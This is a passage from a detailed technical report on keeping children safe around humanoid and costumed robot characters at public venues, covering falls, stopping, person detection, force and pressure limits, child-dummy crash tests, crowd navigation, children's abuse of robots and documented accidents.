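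A robot that locks its joints in the middle of a step may still tip over. The study group recommends assuming that any locked pose is unstable. A category 1 stop is better, because the robot can sit or crouch before losing power, but this requires a working controller, working motors and enough charge. Without all three, the robot may have no safe way to stop. An employee who presses an emergency stop beside a crowd therefore needs to know beforehand whether the robot will sit down or fall.

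### The study group's analysis of stability

Prather and Keller report that existing safety standards for particular types of robot nearly all assume a fixed or naturally stable base. The group also doubts that a failure rate per hour, the measure used in the performance levels, can describe balance. A robot with no broken parts can still fall if a child pushes it harder than its controller can handle. How often that happens depends on how many children push it, and how hard. The group recommends measuring how often the robot succeeds in realistic conditions, much as engineers do with self-driving cars.

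The group proposes a set of tests for this purpose. In one, testers push and pull a standing robot on flat, sloping and uneven ground, and record the largest force it withstands and how long it takes to recover. In another, they knock it off balance and measure how hard it lands and whether it ends in a safe position. A third checks whether the robot stays stable while handing something to a person or guiding them. When the group wrote in September 2025, no published standard contained such tests for humanoids. The group acknowledged that testers could never cover every combination of task and surroundings.

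As an example of how to keep people clear of a falling robot, the group suggests a safe zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. The zone would cover about 8.3 square metres for an average humanoid standing still, and about 2.5 for Olaf. If someone entered it, the robot would stop stepping and adopt a pose from which it would fall away from them. If visitors were on every side, the robot would have no safe direction to fall.

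Crowds also make it harder for a robot to regain its balance. Some controllers work out where the robot could step to stay upright, but if a toddler is sitting there, the robot has to step on the child or fall. The group's proposals are based on expert judgement, not trials, so a venue can use them to decide what to ask of a manufacturer, but not to estimate how often a given robot will fall.

### Falling softly

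Disney's researchers have tried to make falls less violent. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a two-legged robot, 84 cm tall and weighing 16.2 kg, to control its fall. They trained it in simulation, as Disney did with its walking robots. Each trial began with the robot leaning by up to 30 degrees and moving at up to 2 metres a second in any direction.

The score penalised hard impacts, especially those on fragile parts. Impacts to the head counted four times as much as those to the legs, the shoulders three times and the elbows twice. As the fall went on, the score also rewarded the robot for approaching a final pose that an artist or operator had chosen, so that it could land in character or in a good position to get up.

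Across 32,768 simulated falls, the trained policy produced much lower average and peak forces than three common responses to a fall: cutting the motors' torque, letting the joints go soft, and freezing them. Its results also varied less. A frozen robot fell like a single solid object, while a limp one moved less predictably.

In a further simulation, the researchers marked a battery pack on the robot's back as especially fragile. This lowered the force on the battery in the hardest 5% of falls from at least 3,322 newtons to at least 811 newtons, but the robot matched its intended pose less closely. The researchers also pushed the real robot over with a stick, in trials with ten different final poses, and saw no noticeable damage.

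These results concern damage to the robot. The simulation contained no people, and the researchers didn't measure the force the robot would exert on someone underneath it. The operator can choose the robot's final pose but not where it lands, and a movement that protects the head may throw out an arm or roll the body towards a child. Even 811 newtons, the weight of an 83 kg adult, would be a severe blow to a toddler.

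The method also needs power throughout the fall, so a category 0 stop would disable it. In trials on the real robot, it estimated its position partly from a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that a theme park would not normally have. Strauch and colleagues note that a robot in everyday use would need another program to predict the fall early enough to respond. Soft falling could reduce the harm from some accidents, but keeping people out of the robot's way would reduce it more.

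### Detecting a small child

All the distance calculations depend on the robot detecting the person. Many industrial machines use laser scanners, which measure the distance to whatever enters a flat zone, usually near the floor. The machine stops for anything in the zone, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise a person. DGUV describes three-dimensional zones monitored by laser or by pairs of cameras, and notes that people can't reach over, under or around a well-designed one.

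A character that stopped for every dropped coat or piece of scenery would be tiresome. A learned detector, trained on many images of people, can distinguish a coat from a child. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a factory system that uses such detectors to locate people and lets the robot move faster when every part of their bodies is far enough away. The gain in speed depends on accurate detection. If the detector mistakes a crouching child for a coat, the robot keeps moving, which is more dangerous than the needless stop a scanner causes when it mistakes a coat for a danger.

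NVIDIA has published a design for making learned detection safer, as part of its Halos system for robots. Cameras around the building feed a learned program that tracks people and machines. A second program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in training. A third combines the views from several cameras and discards reports that arrive too late. A simple program with a short list of permitted states makes the final decision, and it runs on an isolated part of the chip. If the images become unreliable, this program returns the robot to its own onboard safety functions.

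In NVIDIA's main example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer. The system switches off the forklift's onboard safety sensing while the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, and switches it back on when a worker enters. That may be reasonable in a loading bay with few people and clear camera views. In a crowded hall, a child behind her father's legs would be hidden from the cameras, and the monitoring program would not raise an alarm because the image itself would have no faults. At a venue, learned detection should be able to slow or stop the robot, but not to override a sensor that has already triggered a stop.

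Whether such a detector can earn a safety rating depends partly on what the rating covers. NVIDIA describes part of its chip as suitable for a high level of safety, but that concerns faults in the electronics, not the share of children the detector will miss. Prather and Keller observe that existing requirements for robots to identify people nearby are far from setting a target success rate.

Certifying a complete system for a defined use seems possible. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept for the trailer example. Agility is having Digit's safety software and AI components inspected at NVIDIA's laboratory before seeking final certification from an outside body. Agility argues that developers should measure how often an AI detector fails, identify the causes, and keep monitoring it in use. These conditions are sensible, but a detector that meets them around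 factory workers would have to be tested again around children.

If children approach a popular character 2,000 times a day and its detector misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss a child every five days on average. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 varied test approaches without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The tests would have to include children who were crouching, crawling, wearing costumes or half hidden by a pushchair.

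Some children will be out of view however good the software is. For example, a camera 1.5 m above the floor that can see up to 30 degrees below the horizontal would lose sight of a child one metre tall within about 0.9 m, and of a child crouching at 60 cm within about 1.6 m. The robot could lose sight of both just as they came close enough to touch. Scanners near the floor on every side would cover much of that gap, and overhead cameras would reveal some of the children standing behind adults.

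Where a gap remains, the robot can set its speed based on the distance to the nearest place a child could be hidden from view, rather than to the nearest child it can see. If a visitor stands one metre away, a child could run out from behind him. The robot in the earlier example couldn't stop in time at 0.5 metres a second, but at 0.1 metres a second it could stop with about half a metre to spare, before allowances.

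## How hard a robot can safely touch a child

Some robot characters touch children on purpose, such as when they hug visitors, and even those that keep their distance will touch some children by accident. Power and force limiting has to keep both kinds of contact within limits that depend on the part of the body. The published limits are based on data from adults, so designers must rely largely on physics and a few crash tests with dummies to set limits for children.

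### Impact, clamping and pressure

In a brief impact, the robot hits someone who is free to move away, and the force peaks and fades within half a second. In clamping, the robot traps part of the body against a wall, the floor or another part of itself and keeps pressing. People tolerate a short load better than a long one so the limit for a brief impact is usually twice the limit for clamping.

Each kind of contact has a force limit and a pressure limit, where pressure is force divided by the contact area. A push of 110 newtons from a flat palm of 10 cm² produces a pressure of 11 N/cm². The same push from the edge of a plastic shell, touching only 0.5 cm², produces 220 N/cm², well above the adult pressure limit for the abdomen.

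A soft robot can have the opposite problem, staying within the pressure limits but applying too much total force. In *Study of Children’s Hugging for Interactive Robot Design*, Disney's researchers had 28 children aged 4 to 10 hug a doll fitted with pressure sensors. The hardest hugs reached about 1.8 newtons per square centimetre, far below the pressure limits. But if a padded robot hugged a child at that pressure over 100 square centimetres of her chest, the total force would be about 180 newtons, more than the adult limit for clamping the chest.

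### Limits measured on adults

The table gives some of the limits in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). ISO/TS 15066 uses the same limits. Stiffness is the force needed to press the body in by one millimetre, and the test equipment simulates it with a spring.

| Part of the body | Clamping force | Brief impact force | Clamping pressure | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No extra allowance | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
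| Face | 65 N | No extra allowance | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 60 N/mm |

The limits differ by body part because some parts are better protected than others. Thick muscle protects the thigh, but the abdomen has organs close to the surface with no ribs in front of them. DGUV wants designers to keep robots away from the head altogether, and a robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

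The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the adults began to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO carried the limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its current standard for industrial robot systems.

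None of these numbers was measured on a child, though ISO (2016) notes that the specification's principles can be useful for robots outside industry. A robot that exceeds an adult limit is unsuitable for contact with children, but one that stays below it may still hurt them.

### The force of a kick

A simple model shows how speed and weight affect the force. It treats the robot's leg and the child as two masses, m₁ and m₂, with a spring between them that represents the child's soft tissue. The leg arrives at speed v and the child is standing still. As the spring compresses, the leg slows down and the child speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed.

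Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). Subtracting the energy of the two moving masses from the leg's original energy gives the energy E stored in the tissue:

μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

E = ½μv²

Here μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k of energy. Setting this equal to E gives the peak force:

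F = v√(μk)

Zanella and colleagues show that ISO's method for turning a force limit into a speed limit uses the same relationship.

Suppose a robot's 3 kg leg kicks an 18 kg child, about the weight of a five-year-old, at 3 metres a second. The reduced mass is about 2.6 kg and the energy is 11.6 joules. If the child's abdomen has the stiffness the table gives for an adult's, 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 480 newtons, more than twice the adult limit of 220 newtons for a brief impact to the abdomen. The leg would have to move at less than 1.4 metres a second to stay below that limit.

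The same kick would hit a 75 kg adult slightly harder, with a peak of about 510 newtons, because a heavier body gives way less. But at peak force the child is already moving backwards at 0.43 metres a second, compared with 0.12 for the adult, so the child is much more likely to fall.

The model leaves out several things that could make the kick worse:

- It assumes that the leg is coasting. A powered leg keeps pushing, and a motion policy may respond to the resistance by pushing harder. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) therefore argues that predictions of contact force have to include the robot's controller.
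- The leg is attached to a body. If part of the body moves with it, so that the effective mass is 6 kg, the peak force rises to about 640 newtons. ISO's rule of thumb for robot arms is half the moving mass plus the load, which Zanella and colleagues consider often too cautious but sometimes unsafe, depending on the robot's pose.
- A real body doesn't behave like a perfect spring, and a child's tissue may be softer or stiffer than an adult's.
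- The force says nothing about the area of contact. A toe cap and a flat foam foot can produce the same force and very different injuries.

### Crash tests with a child dummy

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports the most detailed public tests of robots hitting a child dummy. The tests, at a Swiss car-crash centre, used Qolo, a wheeled mobility device for people who can't use their legs. It weighed 60 kg empty, like some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. Rails guided it into the other dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and about 3.1 metres a second, hitting them with a flat nylon plate.

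The child dummy was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg, representing a child of three to five. The adult dummy was 1.8 m tall and weighed 81.5 kg. The researchers aimed at the child's head, chest and lower legs but only at the adult's lower legs, because a low robot would usually hit an adult there.

For the head, they used the head injury criterion, or HIC, which car makers use to estimate the risk of skull fracture and brain injury:

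HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), between times t₁ and t₂, in seconds. The software calculates this for every interval of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest result. An average of 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 420. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the result by almost six. In European car tests, a HIC of 500 in a child dummy corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury.

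For the chest, the researchers measured how far the ribs bent inwards. The percentages in the table are estimated chances of a serious injury, except for the adult's shin, where they are estimated chances of a moderate injury such as a fracture.

| Speed | Child's head, 133 kg robot | Child's chest, 60 kg robot | Child's chest, 133 kg robot | Adult's shin, 133 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | HIC 10, about 0% | 5.5 mm, 0.4% | 6.0 mm, 0.5% | 7.7% |
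| 1.5 m/s | HIC 44, 0.1% | 8.3 mm, 1.1% | 9.3 mm, 1.6% | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | HIC 549, 14% | 23.5 mm, 32% | 27.6 mm, 51% | 33% |

At the highest speed, the child's neck was also at risk. The heavier robot's blow to the chest stretched the neck with a force of 1.63 kilonewtons, slightly above 1.55 kilonewtons, the researchers' reference value for a 20% chance of serious injury.

The danger depends on the combined speed of the robot and the child. Few robot characters move at 3.1 metres a second, the speed in the worst test, but a child who runs at 3 metres a second into a stopped robot hits it almost as fast. In the researchers' simulations, a small child walking at 1.5 metres a second could get a concussion from hitting her head on a hard robot moving at only 0.15 metres a second.

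A speed of 1.5 metres a second is not clearly safe either. In that test the child's head reached a peak acceleration of 61.6 g, and Paez-Granados and Billard cite a concussion threshold for young people of about 62 g, with a wide margin of error. The HIC was low because it estimates the risk of injuries more serious than concussion. It also doesn't account for rotation of the head, which can injure the brain. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) cites an experimental study that found the HIC poorly suited to robot collisions and proposed contact force as a better predictor of broken bones.

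The measured forces give a rough check on the spring model, which predicts that force rises in proportion to speed. When the 60 kg robot hit the chest, the peak force was 361 newtons at 1.0 metre a second and 1,258 at 3.1, which is close to proportional. For the head, the force rose from 810 to 4,864 newtons, and the higher figure is nearly twice what the model would predict from the lower one. The model may therefore badly underestimate the force of a fast blow to the head.

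Even the slowest blow to the chest exceeded 280 newtons, the pain-based limit for adults, although the estimated chance of serious injury was below 1%. The limits are strict because they aim to prevent pain and minor injury, which is sensible for a theme park, where bruising a child would count as an accident even if no bone broke.

The injury estimates are uncertain because Paez-Granados and Billard had to scale most of them from adult data. They also used only one size of child dummy, and a dummy can't show organ damage, which can occur even when no ribs break. In an earlier Japanese study, *Estimating child collision injury based on automotive accident data* (2013), Fujikawa, Kubota and colleagues ran mobile robots into a dummy of a six-year-old and concluded that manufacturers should consider head injuries before using such robots around children.

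### Work on new limits

ISO's robotics committee has a working group on biomechanical data, and in June 2025 it began work on *Collaborative Safety*, a successor to part of ISO/TS 15066 that will cover contact thresholds. The project notice doesn't mention children.

A separate draft for machinery in general, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers adults only and excludes contact above the shoulders. It allows impacts of up to 120 newtons if the machine hits the same person no more than once a day, and 44 newtons if it may hit them more often. This distinction is useful for a popular character, since a child may come back for several hugs in one visit. The kick in the example would be four times the 120-newton limit. ISO sent the draft back to its committee and had not published a final version as of May 2026.

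Test methods are also at an early stage. ISO's *Robotics* (2020) describes collision and surface temperature tests for personal care robots, but warns that few laboratories had tried the methods when it was published.

Until limits for children exist, a developer can at least measure a robot's contact force at the height of a child's head, chest and hands, and set limits well below the adult values. The size of that margin is a judgement that a paediatric injury specialist should help make.

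### Injuries that a force limit can miss

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoid robots by type. The robot fell onto someone in 18, struck someone with its arm or torso in 15, crushed or pinched someone while handing something over in 12, hit someone with a swinging leg in 10, and startled someone in 8. These figures suggest that testing only for simple blows would miss many accidents, though they don't measure how often such accidents would happen around children.

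The centre of the child dummy's head was 84 cm from the floor. A humanoid of average height with human proportions has hands that hang at roughly 60 to 80 cm and elbows at about one metre, so a gesture that would brush an adult's hip can hit a small child in the face. If a hand with an effective mass of 1 kg hits a child's 2.7 kg head at 1 metre a second, the peak force is about 230 newtons, assuming the facial stiffness in the table. That is more than three times the adult limit for the face. The hand would have to move at less than 0.28 metres a second to stay within the limit.

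Much less force can injure an eye. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), an older version of the machinery draft, ruled out any contact within 50 mm of the eye, an area that covers most of a small child's face.

A robot can press much harder near a joint than at the end of its arm. The torque limit that keeps the force at a robot's hand to 40 newtons still allows 500 newtons on a finger caught 2 cm from the elbow's hinge. A child's fingers also fit into gaps too narrow for an adult's. Designers can cover such gaps with a flexible skin, or make them too small for a finger to enter or too wide to pinch one.

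Long hair or a scarf can wind around a turning joint without producing enough resistance for the robot to detect. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A four-year-old can't be expected to find it, so a staff member has to be close enough to use it. On a two-legged robot, the release must also not make the robot fall on the child.

Every impact in the Swiss tests knocked the dummy over. At 1.0 metre a second, the blow had less than a 1% chance of seriously injuring the child, but hitting the concrete floor afterwards had a 38% to 62% chance. Across all speeds, 7 of the child dummy's 14 falls had more than a 50% chance of causing a serious head injury.

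These tests show how bad a fall can be but not how often a push causes a fall, because a dummy can't take a step or put out its hands to catch itself. Even so, a robot that stays within every force limit can still badly injure a child by tipping her over. A venue can reduce the harm by using a softer floor, as playgrounds do, and by keeping the robot away from steps and hard edges.

A hot surface can burn a child who touches it even gently. A costume keeps a hot motor, such as the one in the Olaf robot's neck, away from visitors' hands only while the costume is intact. Staff should therefore measure the temperature of every surface a child can reach, including the inside of sleeves and collars, after a long session on a hot day.

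A 500 watt-hour battery pack, an assumed but plausible size for a small humanoid, stores about 1.8 million joules, some 155,000 times the energy of the kick. A hard fall can damage a lithium battery without visible signs, and the battery may catch fire later. After a fall, a robot should leave the public area until someone has checked it, even if it gets up and seems fine.

### What padding and lighter limbs achieve

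Padding spreads the force over a larger area and makes the impact last longer. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, replacing a hard plastic surface with rubber cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82% and the head injury criterion (HIC) by up to 93%.

Padding helps less where the body is already soft. In the kick example, the child's abdomen compresses by almost 5 cm, so a pad 1 cm thick makes little difference. A skull hardly compresses, so padding helps much more there. If a bare 1 kg hand hits a child's forehead at 1 metre a second, the peak force is about 330 newtons. A pad as soft as an abdomen would compress by about 8 mm and lower the peak to about 80 newtons, which is below the adult limit. Designers should therefore start by padding the hands, elbows and other parts that could reach a child's head.

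Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, tested a thin material that is soft to the touch but stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight on it from one metre, a 6 mm layer cut the peak force by 70% and a 12 mm layer cut it by 87%, which still left a peak of 11,200 newtons. Fitted to a 42 kg humanoid, the material let the robot survive repeated falls. The tests used hard surfaces, not people or dummies, so they show that the material protects the robot and the floor but not how much it would protect a child under a falling robot.

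Thick padding also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues note that inflatable bodies cushion impacts well but take up space, restrict movement and trap heat, which would make hot motors hotter.

Lighter limbs also reduce the force, but less than lower speed does. Halving the mass of the kicking leg lowers the peak force from 480 to about 350 newtons, while halving its speed lowers it to 240. Doing both lowers it to about 180, which is within the adult limit for a brief impact to the abdomen. Making the rest of a heavy robot lighter may not help much. In the crash tests, the 60 kg and 133 kg robots hit the child's chest with almost the same force, and the simulations of head impacts showed a large improvement only below 10 kg.

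Breakaway limbs like Olaf's magnetic arms also limit the force, but the designer has to make sure the exposed joint has no sharp edges and that no magnet can come loose where a child could swallow it.

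## Crowds, children's behaviour and incidents at public venues

Limits on speed and force work best when people behave as the designers expected. In public venues, visitors crowd around a robot, stand in its way to see what it will do, and sometimes hit it. A robot character driven by a language model encounters the same crowds, although most of the evidence on how visitors behave comes from robots without one.

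### Crowding, blocking and hitting

Researchers in Japan have studied these problems by sending robots along the corridors of a shopping mall, and found that a robot can cause congestion just by attracting people's interest. *Will I Bother Here?* (Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that used a simulation of pedestrians to estimate how much a route would disturb people before taking it. Passers-by found it more comfortable to walk near this robot than near one that went where the most people would see it. A robot character usually aims to be seen by as many people as possible, because its job is to draw an audience.

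*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes how children treated a robot when they made up most of its audience. Many persistently blocked its path, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. The researchers counted both persistent offensive behaviour and physical violence as abuse.

The researchers used these observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, based on the length of the encounter, the number of pedestrians nearby and the presence of people taller than 1.4 metres, who were counted as adults. The risk was greatest when a child had been with the robot for some time and few adults were near. The robot used this model and a simulation of pedestrians to predict abuse, and moved towards adults before it began. In a trial at the mall, children abused the robot less often when it did this.

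The method suits a patrolling robot better than a character. A robot snowman that hurries away from small children towards their parents would disappoint the people it is meant to entertain, and some children would chase it. A two-legged robot that retreats may also step on a toddler behind it. Predicting trouble is still useful, because the same signals could prompt an attendant to come closer or end the encounter.

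For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues spent 13 days at a mall and obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a robot. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing, even though they saw it as human-like. About half believed the robot could perceive the abuse. The sample is small, and children may not give a full account to an adult who questions them just after the abuse. But the answers suggest that making a character more lifelike may not protect it from rough treatment.

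Children can also show concern for a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes an informal test in which the programme *Radiolab* asked children to hold three things upside down: a doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a talking toy). They held the doll for a long time but quickly released the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried about hurting it although they knew it was a toy.

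A protest may therefore stop some children but amuse others. If children hit the robot partly to see how it reacts, a language model that composes a new complaint after every blow gives them a reason to hit it again. A single calm line, followed by a staff member arriving, is less rewarding. Acting early also helps. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2020), in *An Escalating Model of Children's Robot Abuse*, describe serious abuse as building up from milder acts, which gives attendants time to step in.

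Theme parks have the same problem. Disney Tourist Blog's *Olaf Free-Roaming Robot Coming to World of Frozen Lands* (2025) describes children hitting and kicking Push, a talking rubbish bin at Hong Kong Disneyland. It also describes them treating an early group of free-roaming droids so roughly that the writer doubted such robots could ever appear unaccompanied. These are a fan's impressions rather than counts of incidents. The writer also expected visitors to either hug or kick Olaf.

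In some settings, the difficulty is keeping children's interest rather than preventing rough behaviour. In *Dancing with a Robot*, Ngo, Patel and colleagues observed 18 children with NED, a costumed robot arm that performed autonomously in an art installation touring the UK. The problems they identified included holding the children's attention, the arm's limited responses and expectations it didn't meet. A child who gets no response from a robot may move closer, wave in front of its camera or touch it. A slow or unresponsive language model could therefore bring children within reach of the robot's joints, even if everything it says is suitable.

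### Predicting movement in a crowd

A robot that finds its own way among people repeats four steps several times a second:

1. Sensors locate the people nearby.
2. Tracking software compares their successive positions to estimate each person's speed and direction.
3. A prediction program estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds.
4. A planner looks for a path that avoids all those places.

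The simplest prediction assumes that everyone keeps walking in the same direction at the same speed. A person at position x₀ with velocity v will be at x₀ + vt after t seconds. This works tolerably for an adult crossing a hall, but not for a four-year-old who has just noticed the Olaf robot. A cautious planner therefore puts a circle around each predicted position and uses larger circles for times further ahead.

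The circles soon fill the room. Suppose each starts with a radius r of 0.6 metres, to allow for the bodies of the person and the robot, and grows by g = 0.5 metres for every second of prediction. If λ people per square metre stand at random, the chance that a given spot lies outside every circle is:

P = exp(−λπ(r + gt)²)

With one person for every two square metres, the results are:

| How far ahead the planner looks | Radius of each circle | Chance that a given spot is clear |
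|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 m | 57% |
| 1 second | 1.1 m | 15% |
| 2 seconds | 1.6 m | 2% |
| 3 seconds | 2.1 m | 0.1% |

In a crowd that a person could easily walk through, a planner that looks three seconds ahead finds almost nowhere to go, so the robot stands still. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* and argued that more accurate forecasts of each person's path won't solve it. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of where they would go without the robot leaves no gap. People get through a crowd because others make room for them, so the planner has to predict how the crowd will respond to the robot's movement.

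Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot navigation planners in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2015). They found that a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. A robot that freezes can still be in someone's way, and one that gives up on finding a safe path may take an unsafe one.

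Developers can reasonably assume that students carrying trays will make way for a robot. The children in the Japanese mall, however, stepped into the robot's path on purpose. A planner designed on the assumption that people will move aside could steer the robot into a child who is waiting to see whether it stops. Developers can use that assumption to choose a route, but the automatic stop has to work even when nobody gives way.

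Even a robot that stops in time may have trouble leaving. While it stands still, more people gather, the encounter gets longer and, according to Brščić and colleagues' model, abuse becomes more likely. Its motors also keep warming up and its battery keeps draining. The robot can leave more easily while it still has a clear route, so it could, for example, be set to leave when a certain number of people come within two metres. Once visitors have surrounded it, only staff can open a path safely.

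A language model is too slow to steer a robot around people, but it can help by not inviting more of them over. For example, a character that is trying to leave a crowd should not say "Come and join us!"

### What happened in the reported accidents

News reports and videos show how accidents happen but not how often, because videos of accidents spread widely while thousands of uneventful shows go unreported. The number of shows is also growing fast. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an overview by the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), cites market research that put China's robot rental business at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast more than 10 billion in 2026.

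| Accident | What controlled the robot | Injury | Barrier | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi, Xinjiang, June 2026: kick to a boy's abdomen | Disputed: staff or a programmed routine | Pain, but no serious injury reported | No hard barrier | Parents went to the police |
| Xiangyang, Hubei, November 2025: kick to a girl's face | An employee | Four milk teeth lost, three stitches | None, according to the family | Settlement after nine months |
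| Shaanxi, March 2026: arm strike to a boy's face | A programmed dance | Accounts differ on whether he was hurt | A cordon, but he was within reach | Handlers pulled the robot away |
| Tianjin, February 2025: lunge towards a festival-goer | Not established | None reported | A crowd barrier | Guards pulled the robot back |
| Moscow, July 2022: chess robot gripped a boy's finger | A chess program and an automatic arm | Broken finger | None at the board | Adults freed him |
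| Palo Alto, California, July 2016: collision with a toddler | An autonomous patrol program | Minor injuries | None | The company apologised |

The Urumqi accident happened on 1 June, Children's Day, at an amusement park in the city's botanical garden. A humanoid robot, probably a Unitree G1, was performing martial arts moves in a blue clown wig when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. He crouched down in pain.

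Accounts conflict over who controlled the robot. The parents said staff were operating it and offered no help, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026) describes a programmed display and includes the organisers' statement that the boy had no serious injury and didn't need a hospital stay. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists both motion control and teleoperation as systems that may have been involved, and records the cause as not established.

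Both accounts could be true, since an employee can press a button that starts a stored kick. What started the kick matters more for deciding who was at fault than for preventing another accident, because either way children were standing close enough for it to reach them.

*Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) repeats a *Shanghai Daily* report that the child's mother found staff "slow to react". According to *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (TVB News, 2026), the parents went to the police, people criticised the venue for not apologising, and commentators called for buffer zones at robot shows.

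A five-year-old suffered a worse injury on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, and there is less doubt about who was in control. Her kindergarten class had come to watch a robot perform. Her mother, who has seen the security video, told reporters that the children stood around the robot while an employee steered it closer. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl, who had not moved, on the upper lip and knocked her down.

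The museum said that a contractor's full-time employee misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部* (2026). It also said that the robot was still in rehearsal and that this was not a scheduled public show. That is a poor defence, because an operator who is still practising needs more distance from children. The family said there was no hard barrier, warning line or attendant, and that nobody had given them the operator's training records or the robot's logs.

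羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026) reports that the parties settled in late August 2026 on undisclosed terms. The museum promised to review its safety risks. The museum had officially opened its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident, and a Unitree robot was still performing there in August, mostly dances and simple gestures.

According to NDTV, a robot twirling and kicking in Shaanxi on 21 March 2026 hit a nearby boy with its outstretched arms, despite a cordon around the performance area. Its programmed routine kept running while handlers pulled it away. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places the accident in a shopping mall and reports an injury, while Kowal writes that nobody was seriously hurt. The summary also criticises the robot's failure to detect the child, but a robot that simply replays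 a dance may not be set up to detect people.

A robot can also leave its intended area. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset route and knocked over an older person in the front row, who was bruised. 中国新闻周刊 reports that there was no physical barrier there either.

In the Tianjin case, the Unitree H1, a taller humanoid, lurched towards a person who had held out a hand. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes this to a programming or sensor error. The word "attack" is misleading, because a quick step to regain balance would look much the same to someone in front of the robot.

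Radio links may also be a weakness. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) describes a dancing humanoid that unexpectedly hugged a student at a sports event in Xi'an. The malfunction was attributed to interference from drone signals, and nobody was hurt. A robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. TVB News reports that an older woman in Macau went to hospital after a robot startled her.

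The Guardian reported in 2022 that a chess robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger after he reached for the board during its turn. The president of the city's chess federation blamed the boy, saying he had moved too soon. But impatience is normal at that age, so a robot that grips chess pieces near children's fingers needs to let go if it grips anything other than a piece.

The Palo Alto collision involved a Knightscope security robot at a shopping centre. Fortune (2016) reports that the robot weighed 300 pounds (136 kg) and quotes the mother of the 16-month-old boy as saying that it hit his head and "did not stop" after he fell. Knightscope said that the robot swerved to avoid the boy, he ran backwards into it, and it then stopped. An independent investigator could settle such a disagreement with a log of speed, sensor readings and commands, if the operator had to hand it over.

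Disney's Olaf robot, which a person steers, also fell over in public in 2026. Disney hopes to let visitors hug it, and it could then fall on a child.

None of these accidents is known to have involved a language model. The robots followed programmed routines, responded to operators or used older forms of automation. Few language models yet control the movements of robots in public, so the lack of known accidents doesn't show that they are safe around crowds. A model that can choose "kick" from a list of tested movements could injure a child as the employee in Xiangyang did, and the same barrier would protect the child in either case.

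### Barriers and queues

A barrier has to stand further away than the robot can reach during its show. It also has to allow for the robot wandering off its route before someone stops it, and for a child's arm on the other side:

clear distance = unintended travel + robot's reach + visitor's reach

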